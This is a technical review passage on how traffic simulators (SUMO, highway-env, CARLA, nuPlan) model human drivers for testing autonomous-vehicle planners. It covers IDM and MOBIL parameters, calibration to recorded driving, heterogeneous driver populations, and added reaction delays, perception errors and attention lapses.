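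SUMO's simulated drivers become pushier as they wait at junctions. Their impatience value starts at 0, at which they make no manoeuvre that would force a vehicle with priority to slow down. With default settings, it reaches 1 after 180 seconds. The driver then takes any gap that avoids a collision, even if the other vehicle has to brake as hard as it can. A planner could therefore face different behaviour from the same simulated driver late in a long episode.

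### highway-env

Researchers often use highway-env, a small open-source simulator, to train driving software by trial and error. Its standard drivers combine the IDM with MOBIL, using a politeness of 0, a safe limit of 2 m/s² and a threshold of 0.2 m/s². With politeness at 0, the second test counts only the driver's own gain, so the code's description of MOBIL as deciding "by maximizing the acceleration of nearby vehicles" is wrong for these drivers.

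These drivers consider only their own gain when changing lanes, but they will not make a new follower brake harder than 2 m/s², even though their own comfortable braking is 5 m/s². If a driver's route requires a particular lane, the code skips the test for gain and checks only that neither the driver nor the new follower would have to brake harder than 2 m/s².

A driver in highway-env considers a lane change once a second, and only when moving at 1 m/s or more. The car then steers across, so the change takes time. During the change, the driver calculates an acceleration for each of the two lanes and uses the lower one. The driver abandons the change and returns to the old lane only if another car, ahead by less than the desired gap, is already moving into the same target lane. This check covers only vehicles that use the simulator's built-in lane controller, so it can miss a tested vehicle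 whose planner steers directly.

For IDM drivers, highway-env's randomisation function varies only the exponent in the speed term, between 3.5 and 4.5. At 20 m/s on an empty road, a driver with a desired speed of 30 m/s accelerates at 2.3 m/s² with the lowest exponent and 2.5 m/s² with the highest. The following distance and the reaction to a cut-in hardly change, so traffic that a paper calls randomised may be close to homogeneous.

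The simulator also has ready-made "aggressive" and "defensive" drivers, which replace the IDM with a weighted sum of three quantities: how far they are from their target speed, how much slower the car ahead is, and how far the gap falls short of a safe distance. Adding them to IDM traffic therefore changes the acceleration formula as well as the driving style.

### CARLA and nuPlan

CARLA is a three-dimensional simulator whose Traffic Manager module controls the other cars. According to CARLA's *Traffic Manager*, the module extends a box along each vehicle's planned path to look for possible collisions, then checks traffic lights, stop signs and priority at junctions. A PID controller, a standard feedback method that keeps correcting the difference between target and actual values, then works out how to reach the targets. This differs from the IDM, which calculates an acceleration directly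 from the gap and the closing speed, although some papers call CARLA's traffic "IDM-based".

In a copy of the code published by OpenHUTB, one car yields to another only if their extended paths touch. When they do, the car yields if its own path is not clear, or if the other car's path is clear and its own priority is lower. A CARLA driver can therefore respond to a vehicle crossing at an angle, which the basic IDM cannot represent.

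A paper may have tested its planner among IDM drivers in CARLA if its researchers wrote the IDM code themselves. If they used CARLA's built-in traffic but called it "IDM-based", anyone who rebuilt that traffic from the IDM formula would be running a different test.

In CARLA, users set much of the variation in driver behavior themselves. A script can set each vehicle's speed as a percentage above or below the limit. An example in CARLA's *Traffic manager* gives each vehicle its own random probability of ignoring traffic lights, up to 50%. One study using CARLA's traffic could therefore have tested its vehicle among law-abiding drivers, and another among drivers who often run red lights.

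NuPlan's reactive cars use the IDM but have no lane-change rule, so a planner tested in nuPlan encounters cars moving in front of it from another lane only where lanes merge. Two other research simulators, MetaDrive and Waymax, also offer IDM drivers. MetaDrive's can change lanes, while Waymax's follow their recorded paths and use the IDM only to set their speed.

| Simulator | How drivers set speed | Lane changes | How drivers differ by default | What triggers a reaction to a merging car |
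| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SUMO | Modified Krauß rule; IDM optional | LC2013, completed instantly | Desired speed; random slowing | The car arriving in the lane, or an earlier request for room |
| highway-env | IDM, with braking capped at 6 m/s² | MOBIL with p = 0, considered once a second | Little, even when randomised: only the exponent in the speed term varies | The car becoming the nearest one ahead in the lane |
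| CARLA | Target speed and PID controller | Its own rules, without MOBIL | Mostly as the user sets them | Overlapping paths, then priority |
| nuPlan | IDM | None | Starting position and speed, taken from the recording | The car becoming the nearest one ahead in the lane |

### "IDM traffic" names several different tests

Even simulators that use the same formula can set its parameters to very different values. The next table compares the values that Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing used in 2000 with the defaults in SUMO's IDM option and in highway-env. The last two rows apply the formula to a driver who is travelling at 20 m/s and wants to reach 30 m/s.

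| | Original values | SUMO's IDM option | highway-env |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time gap, T | 1.6 s | 1.0 s | 1.5 s |
| Smallest gap, s0 | 2 m | 2.5 m | 5 m |
| Strongest acceleration, a | 0.73 m/s² | 2.6 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| Comfortable braking, b | 1.67 m/s² | 4.5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| Steady gap at 20 m/s | 38 m | 25 m | 40 m |
| Braking when a car at the same speed cuts in 15 m ahead | 3.2 m/s² | 3.8 m/s² | 9.6 m/s², capped at 6 |

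highway-env's *Behavior* lists the smallest gap as 10 m. That figure includes a 5 m car length, because the simulator measures distance between the centres of cars instead of from bumper to bumper. Someone who copied the 10 m into a simulator that measures between bumpers would make every driver keep an extra 5 m when stationary.

The steady gap determines how much room a planner has to merge. SUMO's IDM drivers leave 25 m at this speed and highway-env's leave 40 m, so the same planner might merge easily in highway-env but wait a long time in SUMO. The simulators also differ in how the driver behind reacts to a merge. In highway-env, that driver brakes at the cap even when the merging car matches its speed. If a test penalises planners for causing hard braking, the same manoeuvre would therefore bring a larger penalty in highway-env than elsewhere.

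The comfortable braking value, b, matters when the tested vehicle stops. Braking steadily from 20 m/s takes 120 m at 1.67 m/s² but 40 m at 5 m/s². An IDM driver's braking tends towards b as it approaches a stationary car, so highway-env's drivers, which use the higher value, come much closer before they brake hard. A planner that monitors the car behind might classify this as a threat and make the tested vehicle move off again.

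Running SUMO without selecting the IDM also changes the result. For the same cut-in, Krauß's published formula, with SUMO's default values and no random slowing, gives braking of about 1.4 m/s², averaged over a one-second step. That is less than half the figure for SUMO's IDM option.

### What to report

Because of these differences, "we tested the planner in IDM traffic" leaves out most of what another team would need to repeat the test. Naming the simulator isn't enough either, because its standard drivers can be replaced. Jiang and colleagues used highway-env with their own driver models. They published the formulas, fitted parameters and fitting procedure for the rule-based ones, so others can rebuild the same drivers.

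A test report should state:

- **Software:** the simulator and its version, with any changes to its code. The change to SUMO's speed defaults in version 1.0.0 shows why the version matters.
- **Car-following rule:** the exact formula, every parameter value, the cap on braking, and whether gaps run between bumpers or between centres.
- **Timing:** the simulation's time step, the method for updating positions, and how often drivers reconsider their speed and lane.
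- **Lane-change rule:** its parameters and how long a change takes, or a statement that drivers never change lane. For MOBIL, the parameters are the politeness factor, safe limit, threshold and any bias towards one lane.
- **Reaction to the tested vehicle:** when it counts as being in a driver's lane, and whether drivers can respond to its indicators or to a request for room.
- **Variety:** which parameters differ between drivers, the distribution they come from, the random seeds and the number of runs.
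- **Scene:** the number of vehicles, their starting positions, speeds and routes, and which road users follow recorded tracks.
- **Junctions:** how drivers treat traffic lights and priority, including any chance that they ignore them and any impatience that builds up.
- **Crashes and blockages:** whether vehicles stay in place, disappear or move elsewhere.

CARLA's code contains thresholds for removing vehicles that have stood still for 90 seconds, or 180 seconds at a red light. SUMO has a setting that moves a stuck vehicle elsewhere after it has waited for a set time. If the tested vehicle and a simulated driver are each waiting for the other, either mechanism could clear the road and let the planner finish the episode even though it failed to resolve the deadlock.

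Publishing the complete configuration, including unchanged settings, is safest because even a simulator's documentation can be ambiguous about its defaults. For example, SUMO has a setting for how readily drivers accept small gaps when changing lanes. One documentation page lists its default as 1 and allows any positive number, while another lists a default of 0 and a range from 0 to 1.

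## Setting parameters for one driver or a varied population

A test builder who does not trust a simulator's default drivers can calibrate the model, which means fitting its parameters to recordings of real drivers. Fitting one driver gives one set of values. If the test builder fits many drivers, they also have to decide how to draw simulated drivers from the resulting population.

### Fitting one driver

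Calibration starts with recordings of one car following another that give the gap and both speeds at every moment. They need to cover several situations, because each IDM parameter matters most in a different one. Treiber and Kesting (2014), in *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models*, link the desired speed to cruising on a clear road, the time gap T to steady following, the smallest gap s0 to queues, and a and b to speeding up and slowing down. If a situation is missing, no method can recover the matching parameter. One of their recordings from a German city contained almost nothing but congested traffic, and the fit gave a desired speed of about 1,000 km/h. Treiber and Kesting recommend fixing such a parameter at a value too high to have any effect, such as twice the highest recorded speed, and fitting the rest. In their test, this left the other parameters almost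 unchanged.

Selecting only long recordings can accidentally remove some traffic situations. The highD dataset consists of drone recordings of 420 m stretches of German motorway. Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model*, used only highD cars that followed another car for at least 50 seconds. A car that takes that long to cover 420 m averages at most 8.4 m/s (30 km/h), so the selection contains only slow traffic. As a result, they could hardly identify the desired speed. For one car driver, two versions of their model estimated desired speeds of 15.6 m/s and 29.6 m/s. *Calibrating Car-Following Models via Bayesian Dynamic Regression* (2023) applies the same 50-second threshold but adds recordings of about 1,000 seconds from another dataset.

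Researchers next place a simulated driver behind the recorded leader, at the recorded starting gap and speed. The leader repeats its recorded motion while the formula controls the follower. They then compare the simulated gap with the recorded one at every moment.

Comparing gaps works better than comparing speeds or accelerations. A simulated driver who is only 0.2 m/s too fast for a minute ends up 12 m out of place. Treiber and Kesting point out that a speed error is insensitive to T and s0, the parameters that control the gap, and that an acceleration error is insensitive to the desired speed as well. Kesting and Treiber (2008), in *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data*, add that fitting the gap reduces the average speed error, whereas fitting the speed can let the gap error grow. *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions*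 (2025) uses the gap for the same reason.

The choice of what to match can change the simulated driver a great deal. When Treiber and Kesting matched the acceleration at each moment of one city recording, they got a maximum acceleration a of 0.51 m/s² and a desired time gap T of 1.02 s. When they matched the gap over a complete simulated drive, they got a = 1.46 m/s² and T = 1.27 s for the same driver. If both versions are travelling at 10 m/s and a car at the same speed cuts in 10 m ahead, the first brakes at 0.3 m/s² and the second at 1.7 m/s².

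Researchers also have to choose between measuring gap errors in metres and in per cent. An error of 5 m is 100% of a 5 m gap but only 5% of a 100 m gap. Percentage errors therefore give more weight to queues and close following than errors in metres do, and less to fast, open traffic. Kesting and Treiber also tried a measure between the two.

A search program then looks for the parameter values that give the smallest error. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Car-Following Behavior on Urban Expressways in Shanghai*, used a genetic algorithm that started with 300 sets of values and repeatedly recombined and altered the better ones. They ran it 12 times for each driver and kept the best result. They set limits for every parameter and added a large penalty for collisions. A fitted value that lands on a limit may be unreliable. For two of Kesting and Treiber's three drivers, the desired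 speed came out at 70 m/s, the highest value allowed, because neither driver reached a preferred speed during the recording.

The last step is to test the fitted driver on recordings that the search did not use. Zhu and colleagues had 50 car-following periods for each of 42 drivers. They fitted each driver's parameters on 40 periods and tested them on the other 10, then repeated this with different periods held out until they had tested on all 50. The IDM's average gap error was 19% in both the fitting and the test periods, so the fitted values worked equally well on new driving by the same person.

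### Typical values and remaining errors

The table shows fitted IDM values from four sets of recordings. The Shanghai figures are means, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

| Recordings | v0 (m/s) | T (s) | s0 (m) | a (m/s²) | b (m/s²) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stuttgart street, 3 drivers | 16.1 for one, unknown for two | 1.1 to 1.4 | 1.5 to 2.8 | 1.0 to 1.6 | 0.6 to 3.2 |
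| Shanghai expressways, 42 drivers | 29.3 ± 6.9 | 0.88 ± 0.33 | 1.6 ± 1.0 | 0.84 ± 0.28 | 0.82 ± 0.73 |
| highD, slow traffic, 20 drivers | 16.9 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 0.55 | 2.1 |
| Michigan, 20 to 40 m/s, one shared driver | 37 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The Stuttgart values come from Kesting and Treiber. The highD values come from Zhang and Sun, who estimated a typical driver for the whole group. The Michigan values come from *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2021). The Shanghai and Michigan fits also adjusted the exponent in the speed term, so their values for v0 and a are not strictly comparable with the others.

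None of these rows is safe to copy into a different kind of test. Simulated drivers with the highD values would never exceed 61 km/h on an empty motorway. Those with the Michigan values would stop 10 cm behind the tested vehicle, presumably because recordings of driving above 20 m/s contain no queues that could be used to estimate s0.

Fitted values also differ from directly measured ones. Zhu and colleagues estimated the Shanghai drivers' time gaps from the recordings and got a mean of 1.80 s, about twice the fitted 0.88 s. For comfortable braking, the observed mean was 3.1 m/s² and the fitted mean was 0.8 m/s², with almost no correlation between the two across drivers. Using the observed values in the IDM increased the gap errors. The "desired time gap", T, is therefore best treated as a setting of the formula, and researchers who measure real time gaps still have to fit it.

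Even the best fits leave sizeable errors. Kesting and Treiber's errors ranged from 11% to 29%, depending on the driver and the error measure, and Treiber and Kesting note that most studies fail to get errors below about 20%. At a gap of 30 m, a 20% error is 6 m, which is more than a car's length.

NGSIM, a set of camera recordings from four American roads, covers thousands of drivers but contains many measurement errors, including negative speeds and cars that jump sideways. Kujanpää, Baimukashev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of Data-Driven Simulation of Diverse and Consistent Human Driving Behaviors*, fitted one IDM to each NGSIM driver and one to all the drivers at each site combined. The individual fits were better, but both kinds were poor. They acknowledge that the poor data may be part of the reason. They also minimised the speed error, which the gap-based studies advise against.

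### Differences between drivers and changes in one driver

Some of the remaining error comes from differences between drivers, and some from changes in how the same person drives from one minute to the next. Researchers can measure the first part by simulating one driver with another's parameters. When Zhu and colleagues did this for every pair of their 42 drivers, the average gap error rose from 19% to 31%. Five of the simulations ended in collisions, although none of the real drivers had crashed. In Kesting and Treiber's study of three drivers, errors were 13% to 26% with a driver's own parameters and 27% to 41% with another driver's.

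The 19% error that remains when the model uses a driver's own parameters combines changes in the driver with faults in the formula and the data. Kesting and Treiber attribute much of it to changes in the driver. One of their drivers stopped at three red lights and left gaps of 1.39, 1.42 and 1.64 m. The best single value of s0 would miss those gaps by about 8%, even if the model were otherwise perfect. Three stops by one driver are weak evidence of how much people vary in general. Treiber and Kesting also examined an NGSIM driver who sped up and closed in on the car ahead shortly before changing lanes. Fitting the IDM to those seconds alone would have produced a negative time gap.

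Better evidence comes from 20 people who shared one car over a year and drove it more than 10,000 km. Makridis, Anesiadou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing driver heterogeneity within stochastic traffic simulation*, measured how much of the car's available acceleration each person used when the road ahead seemed clear. They sorted the drivers into mild, normal and dynamic groups, then simulated 1,000 accelerations for each group. The dynamic driver was faster than the normal one in 61.5% of cases and faster than the mild one in 70.1%, compared with the 50% expected if the groups were identical. The groups overlap so much that a single acceleration is weak evidence of the driver's type. However, only one person fell into the dynamic group, and the study did not measure following distance.

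A simulation should represent differences between drivers separately from variation in one driver's behaviour. It should draw each driver's basic parameters once per episode, then make only smaller changes around those values. If it redraws every parameter at every step, all drivers behave the same on average.

The smaller changes also need to last long enough to affect the driver's speed. Zhang and Sun found that when a real driver accelerated more or less than the IDM predicted, the difference typically persisted for about 1.5 seconds and faded out within about 5. If a simulator adds random acceleration with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s² and draws a new value ten times a second, the values mostly cancel, and the driver's speed typically changes by only 0.08 m/s over 1.5 seconds. An added acceleration of 0.2 m/s² that lasts the whole 1.5 seconds changes the speed by 0.3 m/s.

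### Three ready-made profiles

Test builders without suitable recordings can start from published profiles. Mu, Zhang and Park (2026), in *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane-Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic*, simulated automated cars that change lanes to form platoons, groups of connected cars that follow one another closely. The surrounding human-driven cars use the IDM and MOBIL, each with a conservative, normal or aggressive profile. The last two rows of the table are calculated from those profiles for a driver travelling at 20 m/s with a desired speed of 30 m/s.

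| | Conservative | Normal | Aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest acceleration, a | 0.8 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |
| Comfortable braking, b | 1.5 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |
| Time gap, T | 2.0 s | 1.5 s | 1.0 s |
| Smallest gap, s0 | 2.5 m | 2.0 m | 1.5 m |
| Politeness, p | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Lane-change threshold | 2.0 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² | 0.3 m/s² |
| Safe braking limit | 2.0 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² | 5.0 m/s² |
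| Steady gap | 47.4 m | 35.7 m | 24.0 m |
| Braking when a car at the same speed cuts in 15 m ahead | 5.8 m/s² | 3.7 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |

The steady gap is the distance at which the IDM's acceleration is zero behind a car travelling at the same speed:

s = (s0 + vT) / √(1 − (v/v0)^4)

For the normal driver this is (2 + 30)/0.896 = 35.7 m. The gap depends on the desired speed, which Mu and colleagues set at 18 to 22 m/s for human drivers. If the desired speed is 20 m/s, the denominator is zero at that speed and the steady gap is infinite. If it is 22 m/s, the three gaps become 75, 57 and 38 m. Anyone who uses the profiles for a faster road should therefore change the desired speed too.

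Unexpectedly, the conservative driver brakes more than twice as hard as the aggressive one, because a 15 m gap is much further below the conservative driver's desired gap. If a test penalises the planner for making other cars brake hard, the planner may score better in "aggressive" traffic than in conservative traffic for the same merge.

The profiles also produce little overtaking. A driver following steadily at 20 m/s has zero acceleration, and moving to an empty lane would raise it to at most 0.64 m/s² for the conservative profile, 0.80 for the normal and 1.6 for the aggressive. With no cars behind to affect the sum, only the aggressive driver's gain exceeds its profile's threshold. A test builder who wants frequent lane changes around the tested vehicle would have to lower the thresholds for the conservative and normal profiles.

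Mu and colleagues took the profiles from earlier literature instead of fitting them to recordings, and the time gaps look long. The normal driver's 1.5 s is above the 95th percentile of the values fitted in Shanghai, where the average driver was closer to the aggressive profile. But some drivers do keep long gaps, such as the highD car driver for whom Zhang and Sun's fits gave 2.5 to 2.8 s. With local recordings, a test builder can form groups from the data. Wang, Kong and colleagues (2025) did this in *HAD-Gen*, sorting drivers by their time gaps and how quickly they closed on the car ahead.

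### The average driver

A single driver with the average parameters of a varied population may not react as the population does on average. Averaging the three profiles gives a = 1.27 m/s², T = 1.5 s and s0 = 2 m. This driver's steady gap is 35.7 m, which is also the average of the three drivers' gaps. In the cut-in, however, this driver brakes at 4.7 m/s², while the three drivers' average is 4.0 m/s². The braking rates differ because the formula squares the desired gap and multiplies the result by a.

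The difference is larger when the outcome is yes or no. Suppose a planner merges only into gaps of at least 30 m. If every driver is average, every gap is 35.7 m and the planner can always merge. In an equal mix of the three profiles, a third of the gaps are 24 m and the planner has to let them pass. A test with only average drivers would never expose a planner that handles those gaps badly.

Zhang and Sun compared fitting one set of parameters to all drivers' recordings at once with fitting each driver separately, and with a model that gives each driver individual values but assumes that they all come from one population. The shared fit treated differences between drivers as random error. For cars, its random term had a standard deviation of 0.31 m/s², compared with 0.16 m/s² for one car driver fitted alone. A simulator built from the shared fit would give every driver the same parameters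 and too much random variation in acceleration.

### Sampling parameters separately

Drawing each parameter independently creates variety, but also drivers who resemble no real person. The three profiles give three values for each of seven parameters, and mixing these freely produces 2,187 possible drivers, only three of whom match a profile. One in nine would combine the conservative time gap of 2.0 s with the aggressive acceleration of 2.0 m/s². In the cut-in above, such a driver would brake at about 14 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver. Another one in nine would combine the aggressive time gap with the conservative acceleration and brake at only about 1 m/s².

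Fitted values can cause the same problem less obviously. Zhang and Sun fitted individual drivers and found strong correlations between the parameters. For example, a larger s0 with a smaller T can fit a recording about as well as the reverse. If a program combines a large s0 from one fit with a large T from another, the resulting driver may keep a longer gap than any recorded driver.

The shape of the distribution matters too. The Shanghai values for comfortable braking, b, have a mean of 0.82 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.73 m/s². A normal distribution with those figures would make b negative for about 13% of drivers, and the IDM would then have to take the square root of a negative number. Zhang and Sun avoid this by using log-normal distributions, which allow only positive values. Kujanpää and colleagues doubt that any single bell curve captures the range of driving styles. At two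 of the four NGSIM sites, the drivers' average accelerations appeared to form more than one cluster.

The simplest way to get parameter values that belong together is to copy the complete set from a randomly chosen fitted driver, though this limits the simulation to drivers in the dataset. To generate new drivers, a test builder can use a model like Zhang and Sun's, which estimates how the parameters vary together across the population and draws them jointly.

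### Changing only the mix of drivers

A varied population takes more work to set up than identical drivers, and not every result depends on the variety. In the IDM, the flow of steady traffic in one lane at a given speed depends on the average gap between cars, not on how much the gaps vary. With cars 5 m long at 20 m/s, a lane of conservative drivers carries about 1,370 cars an hour, a lane of normal drivers 1,770 and a lane of aggressive drivers 2,480. An equal mix of the three carries 1,770, the same as normal drivers alone. If a study adds aggressive drivers and reports a higher flow, the increase may come only from a shorter average gap, which identical drivers could also produce.

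Mu and colleagues tested whether their results for automated cars depended on the human drivers' parameters. Half of the 24 cars on the road were automated. They made every human driver more aggressive or calmer by 5% or 10%, without retraining the automated cars, and ran 100 episodes for each change. The share of automated cars in platoons, the average speed and the road's capacity all changed by well under 5%. The number of lane changes rose or fell by at most about 4%. None of these effects was distinguishable from chance.

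Changing the parameters made little difference here, but the changes were small. A 10% shift moves the normal driver's time gap from 1.5 s to 1.35 or 1.65 s, whereas the driver profiles range from 1.0 to 2.0 s. Mu and colleagues argue that treating human drivers as identical can misstate the benefit credited to connected cars, but they did not run the same test with identical drivers to measure the error.

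*Traffic jams and driver behavior archetypes* (Berry, 2025) varied only the mix of drivers, using 500,000 simulated drivers who were all responsible, all irresponsible or half of each. The drivers play a game in which they choose to follow or pass and receive a payoff. The average payoff was −0.09 when everyone was responsible and −1.47 when everyone was irresponsible. In the mixed population, irresponsible drivers averaged 0.13 and responsible ones −0.13, so the overall average was about zero, higher than in either uniform population. Tests of the two uniform populations would not have predicted this result. The model has no speeds or gaps, so it is weak evidence about real traffic flow.

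Makridis and colleagues report that in their earlier simulations, random differences in how drivers accelerate could produce stop-and-go waves without any lane changes. In the original IDM study, such waves also formed with identical drivers, so they don't require a varied population. Identical drivers are therefore probably enough for a test in which the vehicle only needs to meet a traffic jam. A test of how often the planner finds a usable gap needs varied drivers, because the result depends on the spread of gaps as well as the average.

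### More or less of the same behaviour

Changing the parameters changes how strongly a simulated driver reacts, but not what it reacts to. The three profiles brake by different amounts for a merging car, but none responds until the car is in front of it. More extreme values would produce longer gaps or harder braking, but they would not make the driver yield early, react late or misjudge distances.

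An experiment by Yan and colleagues suggests how much the choice of driver model can affect test results. They drove a tested vehicle through five million short motorway runs among IDM drivers with a single set of fitted parameters, and it had no accidents. They then repeated the runs among drivers who chose each action at random, with probabilities based on what recorded drivers had done in similar situations. This time the vehicle had 276 accidents. Each test used one model for all its drivers, so the accidents did not come from mixing different kinds of drivers. They did not test a varied IDM population. It would have given the vehicle a wider range of gaps to deal with, but each driver would still have followed a rule designed to prevent collisions.

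## Adding late reactions, misjudgement and impairment

A simulator can make a rule-based driver err by giving the car-following formula wrong or outdated numbers. Treiber, Kesting and Helbing (2006) did this in *Delays, Inaccuracies and Anticipation in Microscopic Traffic Models* with their Human Driver Model, which extends an existing rule such as the IDM. It adds a reaction time and errors of judgement, along with some ability to look ahead, which partly compensates for the delay and errors.

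### A late reaction to the cut-in

To simulate a reaction time of 1.5 s, the Human Driver Model uses the gap and speeds from 1.5 s earlier in its formula. Treiber and colleagues warn against confusing this delay with T, the time gap the driver wants. T reflects driving style, whereas reaction time is mostly physiological. The simulation's time step is also a separate setting, although a long step delays drivers' reactions too. In their simulations, a step of 2 s had about the same effect as a reaction time of 1 s.

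The cut-in from the earlier sections shows how much a delay matters. The tested vehicle pulls in 15 m ahead of a driver who is 5 m/s faster, and then holds its speed. If the driver carries on at the same speed during the delay and then brakes steadily until the speeds match, the gap shrinks by

Δv × delay + Δv² / (2 × braking)

| Delay | Braking | Distance used | Gap left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
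| None | 8 m/s² | 1.6 m | 13.4 m |
| 1.5 s | 4 m/s² | 10.6 m | 4.4 m |
| 2.5 s | 8 m/s² | 14.1 m | 0.9 m |
| 2.5 s | 4 m/s² | 15.6 m | Collision |

The top row is close to the behaviour of an ordinary IDM driver when the simulator caps braking at 8 m/s². In the bottom row, the driver closes 12.5 m of the gap before braking and hits the tested vehicle at a closing speed of 2.2 m/s. With braking of 4 m/s², the longest delay that avoids contact is just under 2.4 s.

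The result also depends on what the driver does during the delay. If the road ahead was empty before the cut-in, a delayed IDM driver keeps accelerating at about 0.8 m/s² for another 1.5 s, which leaves a gap of 1.8 m instead of 4.4 m.

Researchers have used different delays. *Augmented Driver Behavior Models for High-Fidelity Simulation Study of Crash Detection Algorithms* (2022) adds 1.4 s for perceiving and reacting, plus 0.2 s for moving the foot between pedals. It cites a study that put the 95th percentile of perception-reaction time at 1.6 s, so a driver with a 1.5 s delay is slow but not unusual. A delay of 2.5 s suggests that the driver was not looking. *Network traffic instability in a two-ring system with automated driving* (2019) draws each driver's reaction time from a skewed distribution with a mean of 1.2 s.

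Mu, Avedisov and colleagues (2025), in *Formation and Investigation of Cooperative Platooning at the Early Stage*, tried several delays on 100 pairs of cars from the NGSIM recordings and found that 0.9 s fitted best. But when the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) falls below 3.6 s, their simulated drivers brake at 8 m/s² with no delay. In the cut-in above, the time to collision is 3 s, so this driver would respond as in the top row of the table. Mu and colleagues added this rule to prevent unrealistic collisions, which is reasonable in a study of how connected cars form platoons. In a planner test, it would remove the human delay in emergencies, where the delay matters most.

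### Misjudged gaps and unnoticed changes

The Human Driver Model also distorts the gap and the closing speed:

perceived gap = s × exp(V × w₁)

perceived closing speed = Δv + s × r × w₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are random numbers that drift over time, typically between −1 and 1. V sets the size of the gap error and r the size of the speed error. Treiber and colleagues used V = 5% and r = 0.01 per second. The driver's own speed has no error because the driver can read it from the speedometer.

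The drift matters because someone who underestimates a distance now will probably still underestimate it a second later. Treiber and colleagues call w a Wiener process, which normally means a random walk that can wander off without limit. Theirs also pulls the value back towards zero, which makes it what mathematicians call an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. At each time step Δt, the simulator calculates

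new w = exp(−Δt/τ) × old w + √(2Δt/τ) × η

where η is a fresh random number from a standard normal distribution and τ is how long errors persist, here 20 s. With a step of 0.1 s, the new value is 0.995 times the old one plus a tenth of η. An error therefore hardly changes during a cut-in lasting a few seconds. Mu and colleagues use the same settings, but their printed equations differ from the 2006 ones, which are the safer ones to copy.

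These errors are small at close range. At 15 m, a typical error is 0.8 m in the gap and 0.15 m/s in the closing speed. If both errors make the cut-in look less serious, the IDM still outputs braking of about 20 m/s² instead of 22.8, and a cap of 8 m/s² makes the two responses identical. At 100 m, the typical errors grow to 5 m and 1 m/s, which could affect how early a driver slows for a queue. A test builder who wants misjudgement to matter in close cut-ins would need much larger errors than the published ones, and evidence that people make them.

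People also fail to notice small changes. The smallest change a driver can perceive and respond to is called a perceptual threshold, an idea that Wang and colleagues trace to a car-following model Wiedemann published in 1974. SUMO has thresholds for noticing changes in the gap and in the speed difference, and both rise with distance. If the threshold were 10% of the gap, a driver 50 m behind another car and closing at 1 m/s would take 5 s to notice. The same threshold would barely delay a driver in noticing a cut-in, which changes the gap by far more than 10% at once.

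SUMO's *Driver State* describes a setting called awareness that controls several of these limits together. As awareness falls from 1, the errors get larger and the driver updates decisions less often. The errors also change faster, which is questionable, since one might expect an inattentive driver to keep a wrong impression for longer.

Some models replace the fixed delay with one that depends on what the driver sees. An approaching car appears to grow, and its rate of growth divided by its apparent size is roughly the closing speed divided by the gap. In the cut-in, this ratio is 0.33 per second at first and, if nobody brakes, 0.67 per second 1.5 s later. Wang and colleagues describe a theory in which drivers brake once enough noisy evidence of this kind has built up, instead of as soon as the ratio crosses a threshold. Such a driver reacts quickly to a sudden, close cut-in and slowly to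 a gradual approach, whereas a driver with a fixed delay takes equally long to react to both.

### Anticipation offsets some of the delay

Adding only a reaction time to the IDM makes the simulated driver worse than a human one. Treiber and colleagues report that the IDM and similar models drive unrealistically and crash with human reaction times of about 1 s. Yet in dense traffic on German motorways, the most common time gap between cars is only 0.9 to 1 s, and some drivers follow at 0.3 s, which is shorter than anyone's reaction time. Treiber and colleagues conclude that people must be watching more than the car in front.

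The Human Driver Model therefore lets the driver correct for their reaction delay. The driver assumes that the closing speed has not changed and subtracts the distance lost during the delay from the old gap. Suppose 1.5 s ago the gap was 40 m and the driver was closing at 5 m/s. The corrected gap is 32.5 m, and with the parameters of the worked example, the IDM's braking rises from 2.5 to 4.2 m/s². The driver also estimates their present speed from their recent acceleration.

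A driver can also react to several cars ahead. The model adds up the braking term for each of them, then adjusts the parameters so that this doesn't lengthen the normal following distance. Treiber and colleagues tested it on a line of 100 cars whose leader slowed slightly. When each driver watched only the car in front, the disturbance died out for reaction times up to 0.8 s. When each watched five cars, it died out for reaction times up to 1.3 s, and crashes began only above 1.8 s, which is longer than the 1.68 s between cars.

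Anticipation helps much less in the cut-in. The driver can't correct for a car they have not yet seen, so they lose the first 1.5 s, and they learn nothing about a car still in the next lane by watching the cars further ahead.

In traffic jams, the two effects largely cancel, so drivers with delays, errors and anticipation produced much the same kinds of jam as the plain IDM. Treiber and colleagues took this to justify using simpler models in many traffic studies. *Jam-avoiding adaptive cruise control (ACC) and its impact on traffic dynamics*, for example, uses one model for both human drivers and automated cars and varies only the parameters. The same argument doesn't apply to planner tests, because a single late reaction can decide whether a merge ends in a collision.

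### Lapses of attention

A driver who looks away receives little or no new information for a while. Yang and Peng (2010), in *Development of an errorable car-following driver model*, combined such distraction with limited perception and a time delay, using a large database of everyday driving. They called the model "errorable" because it can drive with or without errors, and with them it could run into the car in front. *Modeling the Imperfect Driver* extends the Human Driver Model with several types of distraction, driving errors, and reaction times that depend on the situation.

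A rough calculation shows how lapses change the risk in the cut-in. Braking at 4 m/s² avoids a collision only if the total delay is below about 2.4 s, so a driver who always watches the road and reacts after the usual 1.5 s would never crash in this situation. Now suppose that the driver looks away for 2 s once every 30 s and sees nothing during that time, and that the 1.5 s delay starts when they look back. They crash if they keep looking away for more than about 0.9 s after the tested vehicle pulls in. This happens when the vehicle pulls in during about the first 1.1 s of the glance, which is roughly one cut-in in 27.

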